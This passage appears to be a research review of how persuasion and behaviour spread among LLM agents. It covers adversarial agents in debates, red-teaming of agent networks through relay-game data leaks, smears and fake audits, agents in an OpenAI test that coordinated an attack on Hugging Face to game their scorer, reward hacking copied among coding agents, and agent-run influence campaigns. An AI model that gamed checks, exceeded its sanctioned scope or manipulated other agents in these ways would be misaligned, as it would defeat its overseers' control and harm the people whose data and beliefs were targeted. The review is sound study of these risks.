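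*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most models followed the equation closely and Mistral Large followed it least closely. Average openness was above 80% for every type of agent, so the 0.8 in the example above is realistic.

According to *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), agents also drift in directions unrelated to their first opinion or their neighbours', so the equation needs an extra bias term. The two-persuader runs in *Belief Cascades*, which ended near each model's own opinion, seem to show the same drift.

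Relaying a stance can also distort it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how a stance changes when it is conveyed in a message. GPT models exaggerated stances in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted them downward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified negative ones. In populations with no attachment to their initial views, these errors compounded until the group was confidently wrong, while populations anchored to their initial views stayed close to where they should have been.

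### One stubborn agent in a group of six

Abedini and colleagues then used the model to study attacks. They gave one agent in each group a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer and rebut everyone else. They counted how many of the other agents started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one, using only questions that the whole group got right without an attacker.

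The attacker's position strongly affected how many agents it turned. In a star network, one agent sits at the hub and the others, the leaves, can talk only to it. An attacker at the hub turned 65% of the other agents, compared with 24% for an attacker at a leaf and 33% for an attacker in a network where everyone could talk to everyone. Many commercial agent systems have a hub, an orchestrator that hands out tasks and collects the results.

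The equations predict this order. Let *r* be the attacker's share of the group's average final opinion, *N* the number of agents, *w* the attention that each agent gives the attacker, and ψ (psi) the weight that an agent ends up putting on other agents' views, which plays the part of the 0.8 above. Then

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1 + (N-1)\psi}{N}, \qquad r_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w(N-1)\psi}{N\,(1 - \psi(1-w))}$$

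With six agents, ψ at 0.8 and attention split equally, the attacker's share is 83% when it is the hub, 54% in the fully connected group and 40% when it is a leaf. The formula for the hub doesn't contain *w*, because the leaves attend only to the hub.

Adding honest agents should help most where the attacker has to compete for attention. If agents split their attention equally, the attacker's share shrinks toward zero as a fully connected group grows, but the share of an attacker at the hub never falls below ψ. In the experiments, increasing the number of agents from four to eight generally reduced the attacker's success, but helped least when the attacker was at the hub.

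Making the honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive also protected most of the models. But a group of stubborn agents finds it harder to agree on anything, including a correction. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models only to resist persuasion.

### A defence based on trust

Abedini and colleagues chose to reduce the attention the attacker gets. Whoever runs the system occasionally asks questions with known answers and gives each agent a trust score based on how accurately it answered before hearing from the others. The system then attaches that score to every message the agent sends and tells the agents receiving the messages to follow trusted agents rather than the majority.

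They tried two ways of scoring the agents. In the first, they set the scores with ten warm-up questions and then froze them. In the second, they started every agent at the same score and updated it on a random 20% of the real questions. They then tried an attacker that knew which questions were the warm-up and answered those correctly. The table shows the percentage of agents that the attacker turned.

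| Model | No defence | Warm-up scores | Random updates | Warm-up scores, attacker games them | Warm-up and random updates, attacker games the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 21 | 35 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 3 | 5 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 46 | 17 |

The defence mostly worked against a naive attacker. However, MiniMax M2.5 did worse with random updates than with no defence, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all the models.

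Once the attacker gamed the warm-up, frozen scores were far worse than no defence. GPT-OSS-120B went from 9% to 95%, presumably because its agents followed the most trusted agent, as instructed. Adding random updates reversed much of this effect, but three of the five models were still more vulnerable than with no defence. The researchers point out that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the warm-up is the worst case.

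The bigger limitation is that the scores can only be calculated from questions with known answers. An agent could be accurate on everything checkable and try to persuade others only on questions of policy or taste, without its score ever falling. The researchers raise a version of this problem, in which an attacker cares only about decisions the test questions don't cover.

### Does adding more agents help?

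Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, are less optimistic about large groups. They put one adversary into debates between language models. It used coherent, confident and misleading arguments rather than hidden instructions or technical tricks. This lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Neither adding agents or rounds nor putting simple warnings in the prompt reliably helped.

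Abedini and colleagues' equations allow for both this result and their own, although the two seem to conflict. Adding agents dilutes an attacker's influence only if they take some of the attention it was getting. If its arguments are good enough to hold a fixed 20% of everyone's attention, then with ψ at 0.8 its share of the final opinion in a fully connected group levels off at about 44%, however many agents join. A more persuasive adversary is the kind that would keep its share of attention.

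Two common ways of improving a model's answers made the adversary stronger. It could generate several arguments and send the best one, or look up documents to support its argument, which helped even when the documents were poor. The first method is a small persuasion loop, though the adversary chooses the best argument before the target replies.

A stubborn agent can sway others without being set up as an adversary. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models discuss photographs of plants. Grok 4.20 was not told to be stubborn, but it changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. It was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL attributed 324 of its own changes of verdict to Grok's reasoning.

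### An unplanned slogan

Positions can also spread when no agent is assigned to spread them. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated 11 elections on a Twitter-like platform, each with two candidates and 16 voters. Eight models played the voters. Everyone read the same feed and kept a diary that carried over from day to day. Another agent invented news events, including scandals about the leading candidate.

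At some point voters began to demand "ink", which seems to have meant signed, written policy commitments. The demand became a slogan, "no ink, no vote", and then took over most of the messages. One voter held out for a 500-mile wall plan, a "5% GDP blueprint" and a veto on green taxes, all in ink.

No instruction mentioned ink, so the agents came up with the idea and spread it themselves. Bao presents this as an anecdote and didn't track who picked up the slogan from whom, so it's harder to say how the idea spread. Every agent saw the same feed, so a few enthusiasts could have reached all the others without anyone relaying the idea. The diaries may also have carried it from one day to the next.

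The main analysis counts attempts at persuasion, but it also doesn't show whether any of them changed a vote. A language model checked the messages for 25 persuasion techniques and found 125,254 instances, most often appeals to credibility, emotion and logic.

### When would relaying sustain itself?

Relaying sustains itself when each persuaded agent persuades, on average, at least one more. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections. If a newly persuaded agent passes the position to *n* agents that don't yet hold it, and each has a probability *p* of being won over as a result, then

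$$R = n \times p$$

Suppose a persuader wins over 100 agents, and each of them reaches ten others with a 5% chance of persuading each one. Each then persuades 0.5 others on average, so *R* is 0.5. The 100 persuade about 50, who persuade about 25, and the spread dies out at a total of about 200 agents. For any *R* below 1, the final total is 1/(1 − *R*) times the number that the persuader won over directly. If the chance is 15%, *R* is 1.5, and the position keeps spreading until few new agents remain, even if the persuader has left.

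None of these experiments measured *R*, but the figures from *Belief Cascades* suggest it was low there. Over a whole run, relayed messages were associated with an average shift of at most 0.053, about half the paper's 0.10 threshold for counting a target as having moved. A few targets may have moved much more than the average, and original posts by newly persuaded agents may not count as relays. Still, based on these figures, relays alone would rarely have converted anyone.

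The star networks of Abedini and colleagues give indirect evidence that one agent can pass an attacker's influence to another. When the attacker was a leaf, only the hub received its messages. The hub was one of five honest agents, so the attacker could have turned at most 20% of them directly. But 24% switched to the wrong answer, or 1.2 agents per question, so some of the other leaves must have picked it up from the hub or switched by chance. If the hub gave way on fewer than 60% of the questions, it turned more than one leaf on average each time it did.

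That would put *R* above 1 for a single step. The influence could then spread no further, because the leaves could talk only to a hub that already agreed with them. The attacker also kept arguing for all ten rounds. In a larger network the next step might be weaker, as it was on factual questions in Zhao and colleagues' chains of models.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports the largest spread. Models asked directly about fabricated claims accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of them. After the agents had interacted in a network, acceptance among the honest ones ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, and many claims were accepted by every honest agent. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave in a group. But high final acceptance doesn't prove that the spread was self-sustaining, because a few agents that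 keep repeating a claim to everyone could produce the same result.

A single value of *R* may also be too simple. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents barely responded when one or two neighbours disagreed with them, but changed their minds quickly once enough neighbours did. With a threshold like that, *R* depends on how many agents already hold the position. An operation could then start a spread by planting several agents close together, even if one agent alone would convince nobody.

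Silencing the persuader halfway through a run would be a fairly easy way to test how influence spreads among the agents. If they follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model and keep some attachment to their first views, their beliefs should drift back toward those views. If each agent instead adopts a view once enough of its neighbors hold it, a large enough cluster of persuaded agents should hold its position or keep growing.

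## What has happened when many AI agents interacted freely?

Behaviour has often spread quickly from agent to agent, but usually without much persuasion. Agents followed instructions from other agents, copied work that had passed a check, or pursued a goal they already shared. In several cases, people started the process. The clearest examples of one agent adjusting its approach to another's replies come from bargaining and from a message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026.

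These cases are less controlled than the network experiments, in which researchers assigned the agents' roles and measured their beliefs every round. No one measured beliefs in these cases, so they show what agents did and wrote, but not how much their positions changed. They cover how persuasion spreads in a recursive loop, but not retraining between rounds.

### A network of more than 100 agents

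Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human owner. The agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation. They posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted on each other's posts. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so the agents kept interacting without anyone prompting them. They had been talking for weeks when the researchers began the attacks.

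The simplest attack needed no persuasion. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to hand over its owner's private data and forward the message to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, came back to the first, and circulated for more than twelve minutes until the agents hit their usage limits. Each agent chose the next recipient but otherwise followed the instructions.

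A smear campaign came closer to persuasion. The researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to upvote it and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented supporting details, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes.

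Microsoft Research describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which visibility brought comments, comments brought made-up evidence, and votes made the thread more visible. That is plausible, but Bob alone wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third, and the researchers don't report how many of the other agents they had nudged. They also had no comparison thread that they left alone, so it's hard to tell how far the claim would have spread by itself.

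Another attack took over the process that agents used to check a story. The researchers controlled three agents with official-sounding names, which contacted a target about a made-up audit and named each other as independent auditors. A target that tried to verify the audit therefore ended up asking the attacker. Many agents complied. One received three messages within eight seconds and replied with summaries of its private conversations. Others refused, including one that wrote "a chorus is not a credential". The attack used false consensus to persuade agents, but people had designed it.

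The researchers also hid the source of a request by sending it through Charlie, an agent that didn't know it was part of an attack. They told Charlie that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's setup and report back. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, and over five messages Bob gave it details of his owner's medical schedule and disability accommodation. Because Bob could see only Charlie, one intermediary was enough to hide the attacker. Nobody had told Charlie how to word the questions, so the most persuasive part of the attack came from an agent with no instructions to deceive anyone.

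A few agents became more cautious, and their caution seems to have spread. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. No person set out to cause this, though the researchers' attacks prompted the discussion. The shared wording suggests that the manifesto had an effect, but the size of that effect is unknown without figures for how often attacks failed before and after it.

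### How much did people drive?

Microsoft's researchers started every attack, so their test can't show how often agents would manipulate each other unprompted. In a smaller live test, agents rarely did anything unprompted. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them.

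The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and shared chat channels, and a timer could wake each one every 30 minutes, but people initiated most of what they did. The agents seldom used the timers to pursue goals of their own and tended to ask for detailed instructions. One did so even though it had been told to act autonomously. Technical faults were partly to blame, since scheduled tasks often failed until a software update on 10 February.

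Shapira and colleagues report that agents passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to one another. But some of the most persistent pressure came from people. In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret, then kept pushing it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it eventually reset its email setup and lost access to its mail. The study was designed to find vulnerabilities, which a single example can establish, and not to estimate how often such things happen.

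It is also unclear how much people direct the activity on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that only agents may join. Shapira and colleagues put the number of agents registered within its first weeks at 2.6 million. An owner can tell an agent what to post, and the post looks the same as one the agent came up with. The registration count is therefore weak evidence of influence among agents, and it doesn't show how many were active. A study of persuasion on the site would need the owners' instructions as well as the public posts.

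### Did messages recruit agents to the Hugging Face attack?

Yes, probably, but mostly by telling agents about an opportunity to get something they already wanted.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

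The agents had a lot in common before anyone mentioned Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model. Many also had tasks that were accidentally impossible. These agents were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

The timing suggests that messages mattered. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that the attack could work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

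To find out why, METR had AI agents tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
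| Resetting the program that the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Fewer than half of the agents had an assignment or a wish to help their peers as a reason, even if no agent had both. METR didn't have time to check the tags carefully, so they are a rough guide.

Some agents may have joined because others had. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The tags have no category for this kind of reasoning, so it's unclear how common it was. Training could also have made the agents more willing to accept assignments. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this.

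Because nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, two agents could do the same thing without either influencing the other. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The first agent METR found that clearly copied the convention came later, seven minutes after a mailbox appeared.

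Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. This was close to an experiment in which a persuader is silenced halfway through, but many of the followers stopped too, so it can't show whether the attack would have continued without its leaders. The practice of signing messages cryptographically, to prove who had sent them, outlasted the agents that introduced it. A later group rediscovered the board and adopted the practice from the messages left there.

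The investigation has two important weaknesses. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and that model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR also had no comparison group of similar agents that never saw the board.

### A colleague's accepted shortcut

A study of cheating on coding tasks does have comparison groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to satisfy the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Teams of 4 or 16 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, worked for three rounds. A shared record showed each teammate's submitted code and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

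Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. This probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The record came from live teammates, so teams with no cheats in it may have had problems that tempted fewer agents in the first place. In another experiment Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record, and the gap for the same model was smaller:

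| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Related models may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

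Persuasion accounted for little of this cheating. When the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the recommendation. Most agents (72 of 84) cheated even when the record presented the cheat as their own earlier attempt, though all 84 did when it appeared to be a teammate's.

The agents seem to have responded both to a method that worked and to a sign that it was allowed. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence and with an empty record.

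Warnings did change behaviour. A chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. This is better evidence that one cautious agent can restrain others than Microsoft's manifesto is. But in a related experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the check had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record had no labels.

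Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. With no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but 11% is about 21 agents per network, so most of the early cheats must have had another cause. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

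The rise after that looks like real spread between neighbours. It doesn't show that the spread would continue on its own, because the planted agent never stopped. The spread also depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in these networks cheated.

An agent that picks up a bad habit won't necessarily recommend it to others, though shared code can spread a shortcut without any agent arguing for it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed a rule-breaking agent in each of 140 coding teams. Of the 420 other agents in those teams, 332 read the rule-breaker's message, but agents in only nine teams posted anything themselves. Some agents treated the cheating as "the team norm", and one Kimi agent concluded, "That validates the approach." Among DeepSeek agents with a teammate that posted, 65.2% of those that read the post cheated,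 against 60.0% of those that didn't read it. With only 71 agents, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Agents in markets

Bargaining, unlike copying code, requires a reply, so the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal had to respond to each other's offers. They adapted to each other but didn't necessarily persuade each other, since a price can move because an argument worked or because both sides expected to meet somewhere in the middle. Weaker models got worse prices, which suggests that skill mattered, but it's unclear which skill.

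The misaligned strategies Claude Opus 5 used on its suppliers in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 are closer to manipulation. They would count as mutual adaptation only if the suppliers also changed how they dealt with the model, for example by checking its claims after a bad deal.

Agents in markets also face prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an agent reads as part of its work. Microsoft Research tested this in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Sales figures alone would not distinguish orders won this way from orders won by persuasion.

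### Which agents adapted to one another?

The best evidence of a persuader responding to resistance comes from the OpenAI message board. Some agents acted as recruiters, asking agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' own task but produce information for the other agents.

One agent agreed to do this and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its commitment, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent cited fairness and the value to the group in its reasoning and decided to go ahead. METR pieced the message together from two fragments and couldn't confirm that the agent went through with the experiment. In a similar case, an agent objected that it still had a very large budget, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others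 told it to proceed anyway.

Replies could also hold an agent back. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering. When one volunteer agent's experiment seemed to have permanently ended that agent's run, others posted warnings, and the group became more careful about similar tests in response to evidence rather than pressure.

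The planted code in Vaid's coding teams and the instructions in Microsoft's relay game only spread. Neither changed in response to the agents that read them. The smear campaign is harder to classify. Agents reacted to votes and comments, but Microsoft Research gives no example of an agent that changed its argument because an earlier one had failed.

The recruiters on the message board did more than spread a fixed message, but in a full persuasion loop they would also keep the appeals that worked and use them on the next agent. They could have stored those appeals on the board, which agents already used to share code and hand over unfinished work. However, METR's examples show recruiters pressuring individual agents, and don't show them getting better at it.

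## Can AI agents run an influence campaign without people setting the pace?

AI agents can run most of an influence campaign without people setting the pace. In 2026, according to US officials, agents opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated their messages with little human involvement. People still chose the goals. There is no public evidence of a real campaign in which agents measured the audience's response and revised their messages on their own, but agents have done this in simulations where software plays the audience.

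The targets in this section are mostly people on social media. Neither the real campaigns nor the simulations cover a complete persuasion loop, because the campaigns provide evidence about sending messages and the simulations about revising them.

### What counts as a swarm?

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm by five features. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and replies, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. A thousand accounts that repost one slogan on a timer would lack most of these features.

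The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* notes that the article is a Policy Forum piece, so it makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. The argument is mainly about fake consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgement is most useful when its members decide independently. If one operator controls a thousand different-sounding accounts, a reader may mistake one opinion for a thousand. Older botnets also faked agreement, but their repetitive posts made them recognisable.

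Some of this has already happened. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, their co-author Gary Marcus cites as another precedent a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm with 968 accounts on X, which the US Department of Justice disrupted in July 2024.

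The self-improving swarm and the single adversary who could operate thousands of personas are both forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues call the resulting harms "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward engagement and don't check who is behind an account.

Filippo Menczer, another co-author, went further in Salon in February 2026, writing that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that such tactics are already in use. His main example is fox8, a 2023 network of over a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams and held realistic conversations with each other and with people. Fox8 fits the coordination part of the definition, but he doesn't report that the bots learned from their results.

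### The campaigns of 2026

The strongest claim of autonomy comes from the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). It reported on 18 September that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents from freely available Chinese models. The operators had usually turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

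Unnamed US officials told the reporters that this was one of the first times agents running on Chinese models had handled "every stage" of a campaign. The evidence behind their claim is not public. The reporters also described the campaigns as crude.

According to *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, the Indian Express' syndicated version of the article, the Iranian operation's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them.

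This is probably a network that Meta removed in the same period. According to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, Meta counted four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand. If the two networks are the same, the agents may have saved the operators some labour, but they didn't run more accounts than people could have.

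One of the Israeli campaigns was larger. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* relays the New York Times's findings about IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose agents ran about 1,000 fake accounts and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI models. He also said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the company had bought worked, and that the agents' comments did little to boost engagement. Posting on both sides fits his explanation, but it would also suit an operator trying to inflame an argument.

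Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives a more cautious picture of automation. Every covert influence network it describes used generative AI, though some used it only for profile photos. The most automated was an influence-for-hire operation based in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It used an AI platform to write relevant comments under posts from its own main accounts, so that Facebook and Instagram would show those posts to more people. The operators called this tactic "Mother-Child".

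Meta describes systems like this as working "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post's quotation omits the last four words, which changes the meaning, because a person could choose the topics every morning and still spend almost no time on each comment. With automation on this scale, probably nobody approves individual comments.

Meta also said in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale", and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation. This is consistent with the New York Times report if the agent-run campaigns were small or experimental. Neither source shows how many people were involved, because a platform mostly sees what accounts do, not who supervises them.

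### Which steps did agents take alone?

| Step | Evidence from real campaigns | Did agents do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose goals | States and companies chose them, sometimes with a model's help in planning | No |
| Create accounts | Agents opened accounts on several platforms, while IntelEye bought its accounts | Yes, according to US officials |
| Write | Models produced posts and relevant comments automatically | Yes |
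| Post | Agents posted and coordinated their messages | Yes, according to US officials |
| Measure | A Russian operation surveyed Americans | No evidence |
| Revise | Operators changed tactics and targets | No evidence |

The evidence of help with planning comes from cases involving Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO, a news outlet, counts nine influence operations among the cases. Renée DiResta, who researches online influence, wrote in October that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In that case the model assisted people who already had a goal.

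The last two rows matter most for a persuasion loop. In the article, the officials' phrase "every stage" covers the steps from creating fake accounts to coordinating messages, which doesn't clearly include measuring and revising. The article doesn't mention agents that dropped a message because it had failed.

The campaigns in Meta's report did adapt, but mostly to enforcement or political events. One network in France and Spain got around Meta's rules on political advertising by building an audience with patriotic ads and then showing it political posts. Meta linked the network to freelancers who were probably working for Russian clients. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, went quiet for over a month in early 2026 and came back with ads aimed at Hungary before its election. Meta doesn't attribute any of these changes to an AI agent.

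A campaign by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, and a Russian public relations firm came closest to measuring its audience's response. It promoted the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev in the United States and distributed surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively. An operator could use the answers to choose the next message, but Meta doesn't say that they changed any message. The campaign also used surveys with leading questions to produce "statistics" for its ads, so the surveys about Dmitriev may have been propaganda too.

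An automated campaign can easily count likes and shares but has difficulty measuring whether it has changed people's beliefs. An agent that revised its posts to get more likes might learn to appeal to people who already agreed with it. In a network like the Israeli one, it might also learn from comments that the network's own accounts wrote. Liu and colleagues' persuader had a related problem. It became worse at getting a decision when it received extra reward for a receptive target.

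### What happens when simulated agents revise their own campaign?

AI agents coordinate readily, but the benefit of revising is less clear. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the University of Southern California, tested this on a small imitation of Twitter in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They told ten agents to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 agents, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election.

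The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third and most organised, they met privately every five rounds, saw how their recent posts had performed, and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then combined the ideas into a five-point strategy.

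| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that promoted teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of the posts that campaigners re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average number of posts in a cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

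Nobody told the agents how to coordinate, but giving them a list of teammates was enough to make them re-share one another's posts almost exclusively. Some wrote that they were re-sharing a post because teammates had already done so. An operator may therefore not need to design a detailed strategy.

The meetings come close to a persuasion loop, since the agents measured their results and changed their plans without human involvement. With the meetings, re-shares by ordinary users rose from 1.02 to 1.19 per post, but this gain is uncertain because each condition had only three runs. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from feedback, because the meetings gave the agents both performance data and a joint plan, and agents in all three conditions saw the response to their own posts.

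The organised campaigns got more re-shares but didn't reach a more varied audience. The researchers warn that using the hashtag doesn't imply agreement with the campaign, and they didn't measure beliefs.

### Beliefs set by a formula

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a much larger campaign and did track beliefs, but they decided in advance how those beliefs would change. Their main runs had 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 campaign agents, and a manager agent privately guided the campaigners. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the *Science* article.

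The campaign moves through ten phases. The agents first study the population, design narratives and set up accounts. They then publish posts, relay them, join civilians' conversations and amplify the material. After a pause in which the posts circulate, the manager assesses progress and can revise its guidance or send the campaign back to an earlier phase. The final phase is an evaluation.

Every civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a judge model rates the post, and the software changes the score by

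$$\Delta = p \, \tau \, u \, r \, \lambda \, d \, \gamma$$

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, and *r* reduces the effect of repeats. λ is a rate of change specific to the topic, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence. Doubling λ would double the effect of each post, up to the limits of the scale. The formula updates the civilian's belief directly, so the civilian never has to be convinced.

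Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of simulations, one in each pair with the campaign and one without. The campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by about 0.34. They say these figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. They also ran a larger simulation, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign agents, to test whether the software could handle that scale. It had no matched run for comparison.

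The manager's progress summaries also included changes in the civilians' scores, an advantage over a real operator, who would have to poll people or guess. The comparison runs removed the whole campaign, so they can't show whether the manager's revisions helped. *IO Factory* is useful for rehearsing a campaign and tracing its steps, but it provides no evidence that an automated campaign would get better at persuading people.

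### Does a swarm need to learn?

An influence campaign may not need AI agents that can run it without people setting the pace. In Salon, Menczer described a 2025 simulation in which infiltration, or getting real users to follow fake accounts, was "by far the most effective" tactic. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) suggests why, using an earlier simulation of simple bots that didn't use language models and never adapted.

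Each user in the model has a feed with room for a limited number of posts. When the user re-shares one, the chance of choosing post *m* depends on its appeal *f*:

$$P(m) = \frac{f_m}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The sum covers all the posts in the feed. The appeal of people's posts matches their quality. Bot posts have no quality but are at least as appealing as people's posts. The researchers then varied how appealing the bot posts were and how many bots each person followed.

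The average quality of posts dropped sharply once people followed about 1% of the bots. Above that level, how appealing the bots' posts were made little difference. Targeting popular users didn't help the bots much. When people followed many of the bots, targeting popular users reduced the damage, because the worthless posts were concentrated in those users' feeds and fewer other people followed the bots directly.

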